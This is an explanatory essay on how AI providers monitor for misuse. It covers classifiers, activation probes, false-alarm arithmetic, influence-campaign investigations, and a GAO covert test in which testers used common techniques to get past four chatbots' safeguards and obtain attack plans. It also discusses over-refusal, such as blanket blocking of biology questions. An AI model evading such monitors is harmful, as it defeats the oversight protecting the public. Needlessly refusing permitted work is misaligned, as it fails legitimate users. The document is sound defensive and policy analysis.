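Checking every conversation used to take a lot of extra computing. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes an early version of Anthropic's system, reports a 23.7% increase. The classifiers also led to about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points.

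In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced the computing needed for monitoring by checking exchanges in two stages. A linear probe, like the ones Chen and colleagues used on research agents, monitors every exchange. It adds almost no computing because it reads activations the model computes anyway. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The two-stage system needed 3.5% of the extra computing that the previous system used. The larger classifier also judged each answer together with the request, because some harmful answers look innocent on their own.

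People spent an estimated 1,736 hours making about 198,000 attempts to break the new system. They found one serious weakness, but no technique that produced detailed answers to all eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The clearest gain is the saving in computing. The new system refused 0.05% of traffic, compared with 0.073% for the researchers' own version of the previous system, so the improvement is smaller than the earlier figure of 0.38% suggests. The 0.05% includes requests that the system was right to refuse, so it isn't a false-alarm rate. Finding a single weakness is encouraging, but the previous system's rate would lead one to expect only about four, and at that rate chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time.

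Google DeepMind also found that two-stage monitoring saves money. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google now runs such probes in Gemini. When a probe passed only the uncertain cases to a language model, the combination cost about one-fiftieth as much as the language model alone. It also made slightly fewer errors, though the difference was within the margin of uncertainty.

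Cyberattacks are hard to detect because someone testing their own server may ask for exactly the same help as someone breaking into another person's. Probes trained on short requests did badly on long ones until the researchers redesigned them. Even the redesigned probes did little to stop attackers who adapted their requests to evade them.

The newest results come from Reflection, the developer of the Beam model. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, divided long agent sessions into short segments and trained a probe on more than a million of them. The probe detected 93.1% of harmful segments, while Kimi K3 detected 72.7% by reading the text. Monitoring again had little effect on the model's output, which fell by 4.8% with many people using Beam at once, or by 0.6% when the probe had a processor to itself.

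The probe's false alarm rate depended heavily on what people were doing. It wrongly flagged 5.44% of the harmless sessions in the main test but only 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions. The reported detection rate may also be somewhat too high, because a language model labelled the segments and the researchers left out those it couldn't classify with confidence.

Alfano and colleagues then replayed attacks that had already succeeded against Beam. If the probe had blocked every attack it flagged, the success rate would have fallen from 8.27% of attempts to 0.56%. At least one attack would still have succeeded for 16 of the 88 harmful goals, compared with 77 without the probe. For an attacker who can keep trying, the number of goals reached is more relevant than the success rate per attempt. The attacker in this test also could not learn what the probe missed.

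A provider can catch more misuse by lowering its alarm threshold, but it will then block more honest users. Anthropic calls this extra caution a safety margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, although it knew this would frustrate legitimate users. That can be reasonable for dangerous biology, but it would make little sense for political writing, where a provider would have to block many honest letters to stop a few dishonest ones.

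### Why an alarm is not enough for a ban

The rarer misuse is, the more false alarms a detector raises for each real case. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, 100 of which are malicious. Its detector catches 95% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. That produces 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged accounts is malicious.

If the provider banned all these accounts, it would lose about 105 innocent customers for every malicious one. If its staff instead spent half an hour on each account, the work would take more than 5,000 hours, or roughly a year for three people.

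Checking each flagged account's history can shorten the list. Suppose this check keeps 90% of the malicious accounts and only 1% of the innocent ones.

| | Malicious accounts | Innocent accounts |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| After the detector | 95 | About 10,000 |
| After the history check | About 86 | About 100 |

Staff can review all the remaining accounts in about 93 hours, and nearly half of those accounts are malicious. By this point, the provider has missed 14 malicious accounts.

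The history check helps this much only if it makes different mistakes from the detector. A novelist who writes letters in the voices of thirty fictional villagers may look suspicious in a single conversation and even more suspicious over a month. If many innocent users are like this, the history check will clear far fewer of them, and someone will have to review the rest.

False alarms also add up for individual users. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.56% of a programmer's sessions, independently of one another, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 sessions is 43%. It therefore makes sense to let a classifier block or redirect a single request, where a mistake usually does little harm, but to have a person decide on bans.

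### How investigators find a campaign

In June 2026, OpenAI banned two groups of accounts behind the China-linked campaigns about data centres and US technology policy. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes several clues that a classifier for harmful text would probably have missed. The operators wrote their instructions in Simplified Chinese, and one group asked for English comments in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds. They used VPNs, which can hide a user's location, because OpenAI doesn't allow access from China. One group uploaded a report on how to set up social media accounts that platforms wouldn't detect.

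Most of these clues are weak on their own. A Chinese student in Ohio may also write in Chinese and ask for output in English, and a dissident in Shanghai needs a VPN too. The uploaded report is much stronger evidence, but investigators can't count on operators to provide one.

Some of the evidence was public. Accounts on X that falsely claimed to be victims of a ChatGPT data theft had reposted text from one of the campaigns, and accounts from both groups had quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours of each other. The posts about data theft did not appear to contain text from OpenAI's models, so OpenAI could not have found them by searching its records for matching text.

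The report does not explain what first drew OpenAI's attention to the accounts. Outsiders sometimes help companies find misuse. When OpenAI investigated an Iranian operation in August 2024, it used information Microsoft had published the week before. The jailbreak that led to Fable 5's shutdown was reported by researchers at Amazon rather than Anthropic.

Providers have one advantage over social media companies, which can find a campaign only after it has started posting. In WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, Anthropic says it may see a campaign on Claude "while the operation is still being built".

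Refusals stopped individual requests more often than whole campaigns. ChatGPT would not write personal attacks on the Chinese dissident Li Ying, but it wrote comments about electricity prices for the same group of accounts. When the other group asked for a system to monitor public opinion online, ChatGPT gave general advice on storing the data but no ideas for collecting it. Operators may also settle for milder wording after an objection, as the Malaysian case showed.

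Operators can also switch to another model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they may use different models at different stages of their work. A refusal can still slow them down and give investigators a reason to look at the account.

Threat reports can't show what share of campaigns providers catch, because they contain only detected cases. Anthropic described nine influence operations in September 2026. Those nine could be 90% of the operations that used Claude, or 1%. Anthropic may also have caught others that it didn't describe. A longer list next year could mean more misuse, better detection or a decision to describe more cases.

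### A covert test of four chatbots

Testing chatbots without telling their providers is one way to learn more about missed cases. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which does audits and investigations for Congress, did this in spring 2026 with Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), which GAO released in November, covers two scenarios, a bombing and an attack on the electrical grid. GAO randomly assigned two chatbots to each.

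All four companies' safeguards refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts. The testers got around them with common techniques, and each chatbot produced an attack plan in less than 12 hours. GAO checked the plans through its own research, surveillance and expert interviews, and concluded that they were feasible.

GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new, but is concerned that the chatbots turned it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. If true, this is a good reply to the objection that people could find the same information with a search engine. However, the tests had no comparison group of people planning without a chatbot, so they did not measure the time saved.

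*Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that one chatbot drew a map with roads in the wrong places and that GAO did not test every step of the plans. OpenAI and Google said that the tests used older models. The sample is also tiny, with one scenario per chatbot. If providers normally stopped half of such attempts, all four would still succeed about 6% of the time. The audit is strong evidence against near-perfect protection, but it can't provide a reliable failure rate.

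FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that one company discussed more than 300 of the prompts with GAO. The company classified a third of the responses as harmless answers, a third as refusals and a third as attempts to redirect the user to something less harmful. It counted no harmful responses, yet GAO got its plan. Either the company misjudged some of the answers, or individually harmless answers added up to a harmful plan. In both cases, a high refusal rate would give a false sense of security.

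Providers could do better, since some already refuse much more reliably than others. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes how the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN tested ten chatbots in late 2025. Eight were willing to help plan violence, while Claude reliably discouraged it. Given GAO's result, though, a chatbot that does well in such a test could still fail against a persistent user.

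The Center for Internet Security's *An Examination of Generative AI and Physical Threat Planning* (2026) judges with moderate confidence that models are unlikely to become much safer while remaining fully useful for legitimate work. Anthropic told GAO that it assumes any single protection can fail, so it uses several.

### What a provider cannot see

The mining company could order the letters from one provider's model, the residents' life stories from another's and the institute's study from a third. Each provider would see a customer with an ordinary writing job. Sharing indicators of misuse would help only after one provider became suspicious, and perhaps none would have a reason to.

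Even a provider that saw all three jobs might not recognise the deception, because the company does not need to tell the model who will sign the finished text.

If the company runs a model on its own machine, no provider can monitor how it is used. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that China's strategy for "cyber special operations" emphasises locally run Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI doesn't know why the operators it caught in June used ChatGPT anyway. Threat reports may therefore overrepresent operators who are careless or don't much mind losing an account.

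### What others can still do

A campaign that uses a private model still has to publish its material. It may also depend on a company that supplies the model or rents out the computers.

Many people use open-weight models on a hosting company's servers. These companies could run classifiers and close accounts, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, and a law could require them to. Alfano and colleagues have adapted their monitor to two open-source programs for running models, so the basic method isn't limited to closed providers, though a host would need to train a probe for each model.

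Such a duty would be harder to justify for a company that only rents out computers, because the company would have to inspect whatever its customers run on them. It could verify customers' identities instead, as the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 for foreign customers of American cloud companies. Neither measure would affect models small enough to run on a laptop, and CopyCop seems to manage with such models.

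Repositories such as Hugging Face can remove models stripped of their safeguards or stop recommending them, which would mainly deter casual users. A broad ban would also take these models away from researchers who study them.

Social media platforms have more evidence to use, because they don't need to know which model, if any, wrote a post. They can look for accounts that were created at the same time or that repeatedly promote each other. X appears to have suspended all the accounts that OpenAI linked through the stranger's post, without relying on OpenAI's findings. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate. But thirty accounts in one valley may be too few for a platform to notice.

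Researchers can also study what a campaign publishes. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) examined 2,646 French articles from 84 CopyCop websites. On 50 of the sites, they found traces of the model's instructions or other signs of automated writing, such as stray English phrases. One article still contained a ten-point checklist generated by the model, which listed criticising President Macron, presenting Putin positively and removing all mention of other media as completed tasks.

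This is unusually direct evidence of what the operators wanted, and it fits the rest of the articles. They contained about a third as many quotations as articles from mainstream French news outlets. Nearly 10% shared more than half of their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% of the mainstream ones. The comparison can't separate the effects of AI from those of propaganda, because the mainstream articles were neither AI-generated nor propaganda.

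Identifying the model was harder. Icard and colleagues had seven models rewrite the articles, on the idea that a language model changes AI-written text less than human-written text. The three Llama 3 models that Recorded Future suspected all changed the CopyCop articles less than the mainstream articles. But so did two Mistral models, one of which showed the strongest effect. The result supports Recorded Future's suspicion but doesn't rule out other models. The test took an average of 95.5 hours of processor time per model.

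The study also began with websites that VIGINUM and Recorded Future had already exposed, so it doesn't show that the method can find an unknown campaign. Another language model searched for the leaked instructions, and the researchers didn't check its accuracy against human judgements. An operator who proofreads would remove the best evidence. This kind of forensic work is probably most useful for connecting sites that have already drawn attention for other reasons, or for testing suspicions about them.

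### Who reads the conversations, and who decides?

Account histories are useful for finding misuse because they contain so much about people's lives. In the example with 10 million accounts, reviewing every alarm would expose the conversations of about 10,000 innocent people to strangers. Some might be about an illness, a divorce or a crime the person had witnessed.

Providers also have to keep records to find patterns. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 users have to let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days, and some organisations that test models withheld confidential prompts because of this. Thirty days may be too short to catch an operator who writes one letter a week. Keeping the records for a year would help, but it would also make them more attractive to hackers, lawyers and governments.

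A provider can monitor conversations in less intrusive ways. A probe can check a conversation while the model is running, without anyone reading it or storing the text. Investigators could see only the flagged parts at first and need a colleague's approval to open the rest. These limits would slow them down, and they might miss a pattern that is visible only in the full history.

Public pressure mostly favours more monitoring. ASIS International reports that the family of a child wounded in a February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, sued OpenAI over the attacker's use of ChatGPT. Florida's attorney general expanded an investigation into OpenAI after a shooting at a university, according to an article published by the House Homeland Security Committee. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to accept false alarms, because missing a killer may lead to lawsuits and investigations,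 while a customer who wrongly loses an account usually goes elsewhere.

Companies that host models also decide what counts as misuse. Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application to study mutations that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. It acknowledged that the research could lead to better vaccines as well as a more dangerous virus. Governments and universities have committees to judge such proposals, which can question the scientist. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that companies are making "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight.

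The problem is worse for politics, because people disagree about which campaigns are legitimate. An exile who criticises a dictatorship under several false names to protect relatives at home may look much like an influence operation. If a provider makes that mistake and shares information about the account with a government, it may endanger those relatives, which is a much greater harm than wrongly closing the account.

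Governments could define prohibited conduct by law instead, but a government may want to label its critics as foreign agents. A workable compromise would be for providers to publish their rules, tell people why they lost an account unless the explanation would endanger someone, and let them appeal to an independent body. Auditors could then test for wrongful bans the way GAO tested for missed attacks, by opening accounts while posing as a virologist, a novelist and an exile and counting how many are banned.
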